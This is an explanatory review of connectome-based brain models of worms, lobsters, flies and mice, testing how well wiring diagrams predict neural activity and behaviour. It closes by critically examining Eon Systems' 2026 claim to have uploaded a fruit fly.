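The map also does not show how each cell responds to its inputs. Two neurons with the same connections can behave differently if one recovers faster or has different ion channels. Researchers have measured these properties directly in only a small share of the worm's neurons, because the method requires cutting open an immobilised animal and recording from one or a few cells at a time. Schons blames such gaps in the data for the lack of a working worm emulation. He says the best recordings of activity capture about half the neurons in a worm that is held still,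 and less than a third in one that is free to move.

Some signals do not pass through synapses. Worms make over 300 neuropeptides, many of which drift through the body to neurons with no connection to the cell that released them. Zanichelli and colleagues noted in 2025 that no worm simulation included neuropeptides. Another chemical signal, tyramine, lets the worm's nervous system switch between states. Without it, worms get stuck in reverse or fail to make a turn they had begun to prepare, according to Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns*. A model with perfect wiring but no tyramine might well have the same faults.

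### An atlas of which neurons affect which

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how well the anatomy predicts one neuron's effect on another. They engineered worms whose neurons responded to one colour of light and glowed when active. Every 30 seconds, they stimulated a single neuron in the head and watched the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

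In 1,310 of these pairs of neurons, or 6%, stimulating the first reliably changed the activity of the second. The criteria were strict, so this is a lower limit. Directly connected pairs were more likely to show an effect, but a large fraction of them showed no detectable effect.

Signals can also take indirect routes, so a fair prediction has to consider the whole network. Randi and colleagues therefore built a simulation with synaptic weights from the connectome and signs estimated from gene activity. They stimulated each neuron in it and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones, using

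R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0. Choosing the best possible strengths and signs for the existing connections improved the score, but the agreement was still poor. The wiring diagram therefore lacked something that adjusting its synapses could not make up for, at least in a simulation of this kind.

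Signalling outside synapses was part of what was missing. Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides and related chemicals normally, and anatomy predicted the results somewhat better than in normal worms. They also found 53 pairs of neurons in which one neuron affected the other in normal worms but not in the mutants. Stimulating a neuron called RID, for instance, strongly activated three types of neuron to which it has no direct connection, and the mutation weakened or abolished the response. Some of these chemical signals took effect in less than a second, so a modeller can't treat them all as slow background changes.

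The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing and about how cells respond, so its poor score does not prove that anatomy is a bad guide. The worms were unusual too, because they could not move during the experiment and their strain crawled at only 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second even when free to move, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. But the strong responses to RID and the silent direct connections do not depend on the simulation.

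Randi and colleagues then used their measurements to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. These predictions were better than those based on synapse counts or the anatomical simulation.

### Different circuits with the same rhythm

When connection strengths and cell properties are unknown, modellers often adjust them until the output looks right, as Zhao and colleagues did. Work on the neurons that control the stomachs of crabs and lobsters shows why the resulting circuit may still be wrong.

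In lobsters, a small group of neurons produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of cell fire in a fixed order to move stomach muscles. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit, each with a different combination of cell properties and synapse strengths. About a fifth fired in the right order. About 450,000, or 2% of all versions, also matched measurements from real lobsters on every feature they checked, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. Some of these circuits had almost indistinguishable rhythms but very different synapses and cells.

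A modeller who adjusts a circuit until its rhythm matches the animal's has therefore found one of a great many candidates. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026) similarly warn in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* that, in much larger models, agreement in overall brain activity does not identify a unique molecular cause.

Real animals also differ in this way, and extreme conditions reveal the differences. Tang and colleagues (2012) warmed the stomach circuits of crabs. Between 7 and 23 °C, the three cell types kept almost the same relative timing in every animal. Above 23 °C the timing varied more between animals, and in extreme heat the rhythm broke down, then recovered once the circuits cooled. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018) varied the acidity from pH 5.5 to pH 10.4. The rhythm generally persisted between pH 6.1 and 8.8, but outside that range the circuits of different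 crabs failed in different ways.

These crabs are a physical example of Moore's machines, which produce the same outputs until someone runs an experiment that tells them apart. Recordings at 15 °C could not have shown which circuit would fail first at 30 °C. A model tuned to those recordings could not have predicted this either, unless its builder had also measured the cells and synapses.

Combining such measurements from different animals can also produce a misleading model. Golowasch and colleagues showed in 2002 that averaging the properties of similarly behaving model neurons can produce a neuron that behaves differently from all of them. This is a particular concern for worm models, which combine wiring data, ion channel data and recordings from many worms.

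### Copying a brain without understanding it

The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone can copy a brain without first working out what its parts are for. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he criticises a plan he associates with the economist Robin Hanson, among others. Under this plan, scientists measure how each neuron's output depends on its input, map the connections, and run the result as a simulation. It should then behave like the original brain, even if nobody can explain why.

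Byrnes expects the first model to behave wrongly and asks how its builders would fix it. If they know what a circuit does for the animal, they can look for whatever would make the circuit do that. Otherwise, they can't tell which of the model's many omissions matter.

One of his examples is the neurons that release the hormone oxytocin in bursts every few minutes while a mother is suckling, which makes her milk flow. Researchers knew about the bursts and could reach these cells unusually easily, but they took decades to build a model in which the bursts arose from the properties of individual neurons. The successful model, from 2008, depended on including the release of chemicals from the cells' dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. Someone copying the brain without understanding it might not know that the bursts should occur.

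Important effects can also be too slow for a standard measurement to catch. An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new will avoid that food later. In the rat's brain, a new taste starts two chemical processes, one lasting about three hours and the other about eight, which apparently keep a trace of the taste until the rat feels sick. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on what happened in the last few seconds would find the data baffling.

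Byrnes offers the worm as another example, although he says he knows little about the details. His reasoning fits the atlas. A modeller working only from the connectome would have omitted the chemical signals and could not have discovered the mistake from the connectome itself.

The atlas also supports the case for direct copying. Randi and colleagues improved on the anatomical predictions by measuring the effects of neurons on one another, without needing to know what any neuron was for. Supporters of direct copying can reasonably say that the worm projects failed for lack of such measurements. Byrnes himself mentions that David Dalrymple, who worked on uploading the worm, remains hopeful about copying a human brain. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of Dalrymple's plan, considers ways of labelling many kinds of receptor protein in scanned tissue, which would record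 some of what a wiring diagram leaves out. If that part of the plan fails, the most likely reason, according to the discussion, is that scientists cannot label enough of these proteins.

Building a model from an understanding of what neurons do has its own risk. Byrnes points out that a programmer could easily write a rule that makes the oxytocin neurons release a pulse every few minutes during suckling. But such a rule covers only the conditions the programmer had in mind, so a brain made of such rules might fail in a novel situation, just as a behavioural mimic would. One commenter on his post similarly objects that a high-level copy could miss some subtle behaviour that its builders' abstraction leaves out. An accurate emulation of the cells would reproduce that behaviour.

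Another commenter would skip modelling the cells and train a neural network on recordings of everything a mouse senses and does. But any recording leaves out most of the situations a mouse could encounter, and predicting even familiar activity takes a lot of data. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work by Simeon and colleagues (2024), who trained networks on neural recordings from 284 worms and tested them on the second half of the same recordings. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Extending them to 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

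Byrnes and his opponents disagree mainly about how many kinds of detail a copy needs, and whether anyone can list them without a theory of what the brain is doing. The worm is probably the best animal for testing this. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating its neurons to learn how each one responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. In a simulation built from such data, researchers could remove the neuropeptides, the electrical connections or the differences between cells one at a time and see which behaviours disappear.

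## Fly and mouse brain models tested on new inputs

Randi and colleagues' simulation of the worm, built from its wiring, predicted one neuron's effect on another less accurately than using the average response would have. Similar models built from the fruit fly's wiring have done much better, although they predict coarser outcomes, such as whether a neuron makes the fly stick out its mouthparts at all. Each model covers only a small part of what the animal does. But a behavioural mimic would probably fail some of the tests, because they involve switching neurons on and off or presenting kinds of image that were missing from the training data.

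### Why switching neurons on and off is a strong test

Recordings of brain activity seldom show which neurons cause an act. Suppose neurons A and B both fire whenever a fly tastes sugar, and the fly then extends its proboscis, the tubular mouthpart it feeds with. A is silent only when there is no sugar, so in the recordings

P(extension | A is silent) ≈ 0

This holds even if A plays no part in feeding. To find out whether it does, we need a different probability:

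P(extension | sugar is present and an experimenter silences A)

This number is low if the movement depends on A, and stays high if B can drive the movement alone. Ordinary recordings cannot provide it because they never include a fly that tastes sugar while A is silent.

Biologists can use optogenetics to measure how particular neurons affect a fly's behaviour. They engineer flies in which chosen neurons make a light-sensitive protein, so that coloured light switches those neurons on or off. In a simulation, researchers can make the corresponding neuron fire, or delete its output, and compare the result with what living flies do.

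### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the connectome of an adult fly's brain. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest models of a nerve cell. Incoming signals push its voltage up or down, and between signals the voltage drifts back to a resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a brief pulse, called a spike, and starts again from rest.

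For neuron i, with voltage vᵢ and synaptic input gᵢ, the equations are

dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

gᵢ → gᵢ + wⱼᵢ each time neuron j fires

V_rest is −52 millivolts (mV) and the threshold is −45 mV, so a resting neuron fires if its input raises the voltage by 7 mV. T, which is 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage follows the input, and τ, which is 5 milliseconds, sets how quickly the input fades. The weight of a connection is

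wⱼᵢ = ± (number of synapses from j to i) × 0.275 mV

with a plus sign if neuron j excites its partners and a minus sign if it inhibits them.

For example, suppose j excites i through 100 synapses. A single spike from j adds 27.5 mV to gᵢ, but this input fades so quickly that the voltage rises by only about 4.3 mV, and neuron i does not fire. If two such neurons spike at the same moment, the voltage rises by about 8.7 mV and neuron i fires.

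All the neurons have the same threshold and timing, which Shiu and colleagues took from earlier measurements and models. The synapse counts came from the connectome. They decided whether each neuron excites or inhibits others by using software that predicts its neurotransmitter from electron microscope images.

That left one number to fit, the 0.275 mV per synapse. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the base of the proboscis, fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model's response to sugar is therefore partly built in, and the evidence for the model has to come from its other predictions.

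To check whether the wiring mattered, Shiu and colleagues made 100 control models by randomly shuffling the connection weights. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real weights but in only one of the 100 shuffled models. The real wiring may have had some advantage, since the fitted number suited it.

### Feeding and grooming in living flies

The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the brain's main feeding region. Shiu and colleagues activated each type in the simulation and used light to activate it in ten living flies. The people scoring the flies did not know which type they were testing. The model predicted that 11 types would make a fly lift its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but four did.

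The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types had any effect in the flies, so always predicting "no effect" would have scored 87%. The model's correct positive predictions are much better evidence. Of the 11 types it predicted would have an effect, ten did. Picking 11 types at random would do at least that well about once in three billion tries.

One result contradicted earlier work, which had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to mildly salty food. In the simulation, these neurons reduced MN9's firing. Shiu and colleagues then activated them with light in living flies, and the flies extended the proboscis less often to a weak sugar solution. The model also predicted that bitter-sensing neurons could block the response to strong sugar but that Ir94e neurons could not. Flies behaved as predicted when offered a sugar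 solution 20 times as strong as the weak one. Fitting the model to the sugar response could not have given it this information about Ir94e neurons.

The model was also fairly good at picking out the neurons a thirsty fly needs in order to drink. It predicted that silencing any of six neuron types would reduce the response to water, and silencing five of them did so in flies. It predicted little or no effect for another five types and was right about four.

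Grooming provided a more independent test because the model's fitted number came from feeding. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antennae, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that can trigger antennal grooming. One group has 103 synapses onto aBN1 and the other has 78, so judging by direct connections alone, both should activate it. Only JO-CE did so strongly in the simulation, and recordings from living flies showed the same result. In the model, JO-F also excites three other neurons that inhibit aBN1, which may explain the difference. Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested this explanation in flies.

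Shiu and colleagues could check 164 predictions, of which 91% were right. Without the large feeding test, which consists mostly of easy negatives, the figure was 84%. The exact value of the fitted number matters little, since accuracy was still 85% with a value 30% lower and 88% with one 30% higher. The assumption that the neurotransmitter glutamate inhibits other neurons matters more. When they made glutamate excitatory, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false positive rate in the large feeding test rose from 1% to 16%.

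### Where the fly brain model goes wrong

Some of the model's mistakes follow from its simplifications. A simulated neuron never fires without input, so inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing. This may explain why the model failed to predict that a neuron type called Phantom triggers proboscis extension, as it does in real flies. Phantom probably works by silencing a second inhibitory neuron, which frees the feeding circuit from inhibition, but in the model that second neuron is already silent.

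Another neuron type, Usnea, is necessary for normal feeding in flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it signals with neuropeptides, which the model leaves out, as the worm simulations do. When they blocked a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, flies responded as if the neuron had been silenced.

The model also has no internal state, so sugar has the same effect whether the fly is starving or has just eaten. Each run lasts one simulated second, and the synapses never change, so the model cannot learn. *Connectomes*, a review of the uses of wiring diagrams, describes such a simulation as "a twin of the wiring" running in a single assumed state, which fits this model.

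Success with feeding may also be weak evidence that a model gets other behaviour right. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* uses a simplified mathematical analysis of the wiring and finds that activity in the fly brain is best described by small, largely independent groups of neurons. Stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. If real fly brains work this way, a model could get the courtship circuit badly wrong and still pass every feeding test. The same concern applies to Eon Systems' virtual fly, which uses the Shiu model as its brain.

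### Using a circuit's job to fill in missing details

Giving every neuron the same properties is a crude way to fill in what a connectome leaves out. If scientists know what a circuit is for, they can instead search for properties that would make it do that job. Byrnes argued that brain modellers would need to know what a circuit is for to repair a faulty model. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues used such knowledge to build the model in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024).

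Lappalainen and colleagues simulated 64 types of neuron in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The connectome fixed which neurons connect and with how many synapses, leaving 734 unknown numbers. These included how quickly each type responds and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of connected types. The researchers showed the network clips from an animated film and adjusted the unknown numbers until it could compute how each part of the image was moving.

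Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network only to judge motion correctly, using no recordings from fly neurons, so the activity of its individual neurons was a prediction. They compared this activity with measurements from 26 earlier studies and found good agreement. For example, particular types of neuron in the model responded to brightening or to darkening, or preferred one direction of movement, as their counterparts do in flies.

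An ordinary network trained on the same clips might judge motion just as well, but it would have no neuron corresponding to a particular cell in the fly. The wiring in the fly model limits the possible solutions but still allows more than one. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 copies from different starting values, and some neurons behaved differently from copy to copy. Prinz and colleagues had found the same problem in their simulated lobster circuits, where different settings could produce the same rhythm.

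The method also needs a clear training task. Motion detection is unusually easy to define because a programmer can calculate the correct answer for every clip, but nobody can specify what a hungry fly should do when it meets a rival on a piece of fruit. The network predicts what happens in the visual system, but not whether the fly will turn, land or flee.

### A mouse model shown new kinds of image

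A model can also predict how neurons respond to new images without using a wiring diagram. For *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded many neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching natural videos. They trained a neural network to predict each neuron's activity from the video and the mouse's running speed, pupil size and eye movements.

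Natural videos share regularities, such as solid objects and smooth changes between frames, and a network can rely on these without responding to images as the cortex does. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested their network on artificial stimuli, such as moving dots and noise patterns. It predicted the neurons' responses to these too, although it had been trained only on natural videos. Very few tests in this field use inputs that differ in kind from the training data, as these do.

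The network also worked for mice that were not in the original training data. Wang and colleagues kept the shared part, which had learned how mouse visual cortex responds in general, and fitted only a smaller part to each new mouse, using little data. The resulting model predicts the responses of that particular mouse's neurons, so this is a modest version of the step from a model of the species in general to a model of an individual.

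Wang and colleagues applied the model to a mouse for which they had both recordings of neural activity and a map of the wiring. Surprisingly, what the model had learned about each neuron's responses helped to predict the cell's anatomical type and which other neurons it connected to.

Still, the network cannot predict the effect of silencing neuron A. Its predicted neurons are separate outputs of a shared network and do not send signals to one another, so deleting one leaves the others unchanged, whereas silencing a neuron in a mouse can affect its partners. The model also does not predict the mouse's behaviour. It receives running speed and pupil size as inputs, which give it some information about how alert the animal is, but it cannot produce them.

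### A three-neuron rhythm for walking

Walking is a better subject for predicting behaviour. A headless fly can still walk, so its nerve cord must be able to produce the stepping rhythm without the brain. Biologists call such a circuit a central pattern generator, but nobody had identified the one for walking in any animal. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* reports that the biologist John Tuthill suggested looking for it by simulating the fly's nerve cord from its connectome, which his colleague Bing Brunton called "a terrible idea".

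It worked anyway. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, simulated 4,604 neurons involved in controlling the front legs. Some neurons in the nerve cord do not produce spikes, so the model follows each neuron's average firing rate r:

τᵢ drᵢ/dt = fᵢ(Iᵢ + b Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ) − rᵢ

Here Iᵢ is any stimulation from the experimenter, wᵢⱼ is the synapse count with a plus or minus sign, and b is a constant that scales it. The function f is zero until the total input reaches a threshold, then rises and levels off at a maximum. No neuron in the model can produce a rhythm by itself.

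The model needs four numbers for each neuron that the connectome does not supply, such as its threshold and its time constant τ, or 18,416 in all. Pugliese and colleagues drew these numbers at random from biologically plausible ranges instead of fitting them, and ran the simulation many times with different draws. If the rhythm appears in most runs, it probably comes from the wiring rather than from a particular choice of values.

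They first gave constant stimulation to each of 933 excitatory descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain, and looked for rhythmic activity in the motor neurons of the legs. Only 37 produced rhythms that scored above 0.5 on a scale where 1 means perfectly regular. DNg100, which biologists already knew could make flies walk forwards, was among the best. It reliably drove a rhythm in connectomes from a male and a female fly, and the rhythm persisted despite random errors of up to 10% in the connection weights.

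The simulation also predicted that stimulating DNg100 more strongly would speed up the rhythm. Pugliese and colleagues tested this in seven headless flies on a floating ball. The flies walked faster and stepped more often under brighter light, although the increase in stepping from medium to high brightness was too small to distinguish from chance.

The model also predicted the effect of activating DNb08, a group of neurons whose function nobody had studied. Activating them produced rhythmic leg activity in the simulation, and activating them with light did the same in ten headless flies. The flies waved their legs, as insects do when searching for a foothold, but did not walk. The model correctly predicted the rhythm but could not show what kind of movement would result.

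To find the source of the rhythm, Pugliese and colleagues silenced simulated neurons one at a time and permanently removed any whose loss did not stop the rhythm. In 62% of 1,024 attempts with the male connectome, the same three neurons remained. DNg100 excites the first, E1, which excites the second, E2. E2 then excites the third, I1, an inhibitory neuron that shuts down both E1 and E2. Without their input, I1 falls quiet, and the continuing signal from DNg100 starts the cycle again. The same arrangement exists for all six legs.

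Silencing E1 or E2 in the full simulation stopped the rhythm, but silencing I1 did not, because other inhibitory neurons could take over. If the model is right, silencing E1 or E2 in a living fly should also stop the leg rhythm that DNg100 drives. This would be the most direct test of the circuit, but Pugliese and colleagues did not yet have flies in which light would affect only those neurons.

The model's rhythm roughly matches the 7 to 15 steps a second of a walking fly, but this is less impressive than it looks because the speed depends on the range from which Pugliese and colleagues drew the time constants. The three-neuron circuit also keeps the same speed however strongly DNg100 drives it, although the experiment with headless flies confirmed that speed depends on the strength of the drive. In the model, some muscles that flies probably use for walking stayed silent or had no rhythm,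 and the left and right legs did not coordinate.

A second team, led by Salil Bidaye, started from neurons that earlier experiments had linked to walking and traced their connections. The Transmitter reports that the team found a circuit of five neurons, only one of which is among Pugliese and colleagues' three. Unlike theirs, this circuit can inhibit its counterpart on the other side, which might explain how left and right legs alternate. *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila* describes experiments that reduced the feedback flies received from their legs, and these also suggest that each leg has its own rhythm generator. So there is good support for a generator in each leg's part of the nerve cord, but less agreement on which neurons belong to it.

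### Adding muscles and senses

Feedback from the body may supply some of the coordination missing from the simulated nerve cord. Janelia, a research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, already had a virtual fly body with 67 parts and 66 joints. The team said in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* that it hoped to add muscles and realistic senses, and to control the body with a real neural network such as the wiring of the nerve cord.

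Researchers from Janelia showed a model of this kind at the annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience in November 2026. Vazquez (2026) reports in *Crean una mosca virtual que camina y gira* that the model connects motor neurons to all 96 leg muscles, and connects thousands of touch and other receptors to the neurons that carry their signals. When the simulated fly moves, its receptors respond, and their signals can change its next step.

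The team prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right and found that activity in its descending neurons resembled recordings from living flies making similar turns. When the team activated the same neurons while the simulated fly was walking straight ahead, it turned. Checking the activity inside the model is a better test than checking only that the turn looks right, because an animator could draw a convincing turn. Activating those neurons in living flies and comparing the turns would be an even stronger test.

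A simulated fly's behaviour may not come from its wiring, as with the robot controlled through a worm's circuit. After a male fly's connectome was released in 2026, people posted videos of simulated fly brains playing video games. Mineault (2026) investigated several in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. The maker of the simulated fly that played Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music, said the simulation had trained too heavily on one track and could not play others. Some other projects had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome.

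The Janelia model is a far more serious attempt, and its makers expect some of its predictions to be wrong. They had not released it by the end of November, so other scientists could not yet stimulate a neuron of their choice in the model and compare the result with a real fly.

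## The fruit fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

Eight months before Janelia's walking model appeared, Eon Systems made a much bolder claim about its own virtual fly. In early March 2026 its co-founder Alexander Wissner-Gross posted a video on X of a simulated fly walking to food, grooming and eating. He called it the world's first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. The chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted another version on 8 March. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) described the simulation as "a real uploaded animal".

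Millions of people saw the posts, and many neuroscientists objected. Two days after Andregg's announcement, Eon published a much more cautious account of how the system works. Critics have relied on that account since, so the two sides disagree more about what the video is evidence of than about how the system works.

### The figure of 91%

Andregg wrote that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" using only the graph of connections, weights based on synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. He took this as a sign that the wiring holds much of the information, which would be encouraging for whole-brain emulation.

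He did not say what the 91% measured. A reporter for The Verge who had studied animal behaviour could not work it out (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, 2026). Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, pointed out that Eon's later account did not explain it either.

The number almost certainly comes from the brain model by Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and his colleagues. The model got 91% of its testable predictions right, but those predictions were about which neurons respond to a stimulus and what happens when an experimenter switches a neuron on or off, not about how a simulated fly moves around a sandpit.

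Wissner-Gross's post *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* says the same model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. This matches the model's score in the large feeding test, where most of the correct answers were "no effect". Neither figure comes from comparing the virtual fly with a living one, and Eon's account includes no such comparison.

### What happens every 15 milliseconds

Eon built the system from published parts. The brain is the Shiu model. The body is NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly, and a physics engine called MuJoCo works out how it moves. The simulation repeats four steps:

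1. Something happens in the virtual world. For example, a leg touches sugar, or virtual dust collects on the antennae. The software then makes the corresponding sensory neurons fire in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the signals spread through its connections.
3. The software reads the activity of a few descending neurons, and of the motor neuron for the proboscis, and turns it into simple commands such as "faster" or "left".
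4. Motor controllers turn the commands into joint movements for the next 15 milliseconds. The body's new position changes what the fly senses, and the cycle starts again.

Eon Systems concedes that updating every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. At a walking fly's pace, the brain and body exchange information only about four to ten times per step. That is probably enough for steering, but not for guiding each leg closely.

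A fly has over a thousand descending neurons, and Eon uses a handful. The company compares them to the controls of a car. Someone who knows the position of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake can predict a lot about where the car will go without simulating the engine. The comparison is good, but a car also responds to its pedals in the same way whoever is driving, just as a fly's body would respond in the same way to the same signals from these neurons, whatever produced them.

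### Which part did the work

For walking, the brain model supplies only the forward speed, set by one descending neuron, oDN1, and the turning, set by two others, DNa01 and DNa02. The controllers set everything else, including when each leg moves and how far each joint bends. In a living fly, the nerve cord does this, but Eon's model lacks one. The controllers are slightly modified versions of NeuroMechFly's, trained to imitate walking flies. Andregg acknowledged in his announcement that Eon could not trace the real motor neurons because nobody had scanned that fly's body.

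Even the command to walk may not have come from anything the fly sensed. In *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a hobbyist describes spending about three days connecting Eon's earlier brain code to NeuroMechFly, which produced a five-second clip of a fly shuffling forwards. The hobbyist first thought the taste of sugar was driving the fly, then realised that the code was forcing a neuron called P9 to fire, which made the body walk. Eon identifies oDN1 as the neuron for forward speed but does not explain what makes it fire. The company has not released the code that joins brain and body, so outsiders cannot check whether the fly in Eon's video walked for the same reason.

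The brain model contributes more to grooming. Virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, and their signals pass through the simulated circuit to descending neurons that trigger antennal grooming in real flies. A controller then performs the movement. The hobbyist also stimulated the antennal neurons, but had to write new code for the front legs, and the resulting movements looked nothing like grooming. So the connectome can help determine when the virtual fly grooms, but the recognisable rubbing of the antennae depends on the controller.

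When the virtual fly feeds, sugar activates taste neurons, their signals reach the motor neuron MN9, and the proboscis extends. The connectome covers almost the whole path from sensing to movement. However, this is the same response that Shiu and colleagues used to tune their model.

The Carboncopies Foundation points out that the neurons lighting up beside the fly in the video belong to a second model, the visual system built by Lappalainen and colleagues. Eon fed that model's output into the Shiu model, but calls the activity "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. An approaching object would activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the fly would not flee because Eon had not given its body an escape behaviour. Anyone watching the video would naturally assume that the visual activity was making the fly walk.

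Eon also had to decide how strongly a drop of sugar should excite the taste neurons, and how sharply the body should turn for a given firing rate in DNa02. It says it chose these links by hand, somewhat arbitrarily. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports instead that Eon joined the parts using deep reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts a network by trial and error until it earns a high score. Eon's own description of what it built is more reliable. In it, Eon mentions reinforcement learning only as an alternative way of setting the links, and says that its controllers learned by imitation.

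Whether Eon trained the links between the brain model and the body or set them by hand affects one of the criticisms. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if someone trained its connection to NeuroMechFly. Bing Brunton's team made the same point with the worm-and-fly experiment it published in reply to Eon. If Eon set the links by hand, training did not force the brain model to produce walking. But the walking is no better as evidence, because the controllers could already make the body walk before anyone attached the brain model.

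### Replacing the brain with a three-line script

Suppose a programmer deletes the connectome and puts this in its place:

- if there is dust, groom;
- if there is sugar, feed;
- otherwise, walk.

A fourth line could make the fly turn towards the stronger taste. With the same controllers, the resulting video would look much like the original. The team behind NeuroMechFly had already shown that its virtual fly could navigate by its senses without a connectome.

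The reasoning is easier to check with a little notation. Let s be everything the fly has sensed so far, B the brain model, R the script and M the motor controllers. The viewer sees only the movements:

with the connectome: M(B(s))
with the script: M(R(s))

If B and R give the same command at every moment of the video, the movements are identical. The video can therefore distinguish them only at moments when they would give different commands.

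As the Carboncopies Foundation observes, there may have been only one correct thing to do at each step in Eon's virtual world. The fly groomed when dust arrived, followed the cue to the food, and then ate. Testing a dusty fly standing on sugar would have been more informative. The script would groom, because that line comes first, while the brain model might groom, feed or try to do both. Researchers could then compare the model's behaviour with that of living flies.

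This argument shows that the video is no evidence for the connectome's importance, but the connectome may still have been important inside Eon's system, where its simulated neurons carried signals from the antennae and the mouth. Andregg could also say that nobody wrote the rule "if sugar, feed" into the brain model, which is true apart from the fitted number. His claim about how much the wiring contains has some support, but that support comes from Shiu and colleagues' experiments on living flies, which were available two years before the video.

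The Carboncopies Foundation goes further, arguing that a body with built-in skills could make even a random signal look like a fly's behaviour. This seems right for walking, since almost any signal that keeps the forward command on will do. The argument is less convincing for feeding. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled their model's connection weights, sugar almost never activated MN9, so a fly with a shuffled brain and Eon's links would probably not eat. A builder who chooses the links by hand could get round this by searching the shuffled network for another neuron that happens to respond to sugar and connecting it to the proboscis. A fair test therefore has to keep the links fixed while the brain's wiring changes.

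### Shuffled brains in simulated bodies

Eon did not report a test of this kind, but other researchers have since run such tests. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) turned two newer connectomes, one from a female fly and one from a male, into networks of about 160,000 simulated neurons each, with simulated senses and a body. Both connectomes include the nerve cord.

Sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend in all five runs with each connectome. Muñoz Arias then rewired the networks. MN9 stopped firing when connections could move to any neuron, or to any neuron in the same broad class, but kept firing when they could move only to neurons of the same type. Shuffling the synapse counts while leaving the connections in place stopped it almost completely. Feeding therefore depends on which types of neuron connect and how strongly, though not on the exact partners within a type, and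 a three-line script has nothing that corresponds to this.

Neither connectome could make the fly walk or hold its body upright without a pre-trained controller. With six legs on the ground, the fly tipped over, even though these networks had the nerve cord that Eon's lacked. Muñoz Arias had to add NeuroMechFly's walking controller and let three types of descending neuron command it, which is close to Eon's arrangement. The simulations suggest that Eon's fly would have fallen over without its controllers. They do not prove that a fly's wiring cannot coordinate six legs, because the model neurons are very simple and may lack some property that walking needs.

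When all its senses were switched on at once, the simulated fly did not steer towards a smell, and sugar under its feet never activated MN9. So a network based on more complete wiring did not reproduce roughly the sequence that made Eon's video appealing.

A second team did report a fly that could find its way to food. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, put 172,433 simulated neurons from the female connectome into NeuroMechFly and placed the fly in nine arenas with obstacles and a total of 32 sources of odour. They tested 20 simulated flies with each version of the wiring:

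| Version | Average number of sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 |
| Rewired, keeping each neuron's number and signs of connections | 5.80 |
| Mushroom body disabled | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 2.20 |

The mushroom body is the part of the brain where flies learn about smells. The network had no training, the interface stayed the same, and performance collapsed when the wiring changed. This looks like the evidence that Eon's demonstration lacked. Minnick and colleagues concluded that navigation needs both the measured wiring and feedback from the senses.

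Muñoz Arias rebuilt their system and found that a hand-written rule was doing the navigating. The network contributed a single number, the "valence", which is the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance. In simplified form, such a rule might be

turn = V × (odour on the left − odour on the right)

where V is the valence and a positive result means a left turn. If V is positive, the fly turns towards the stronger smell and eventually reaches the source. If rewiring pushes V close to zero, the fly wanders. The success rate therefore depends on the wiring, but a programmer could delete the whole network, set V to 1 and presumably get a fly that navigates just as well.

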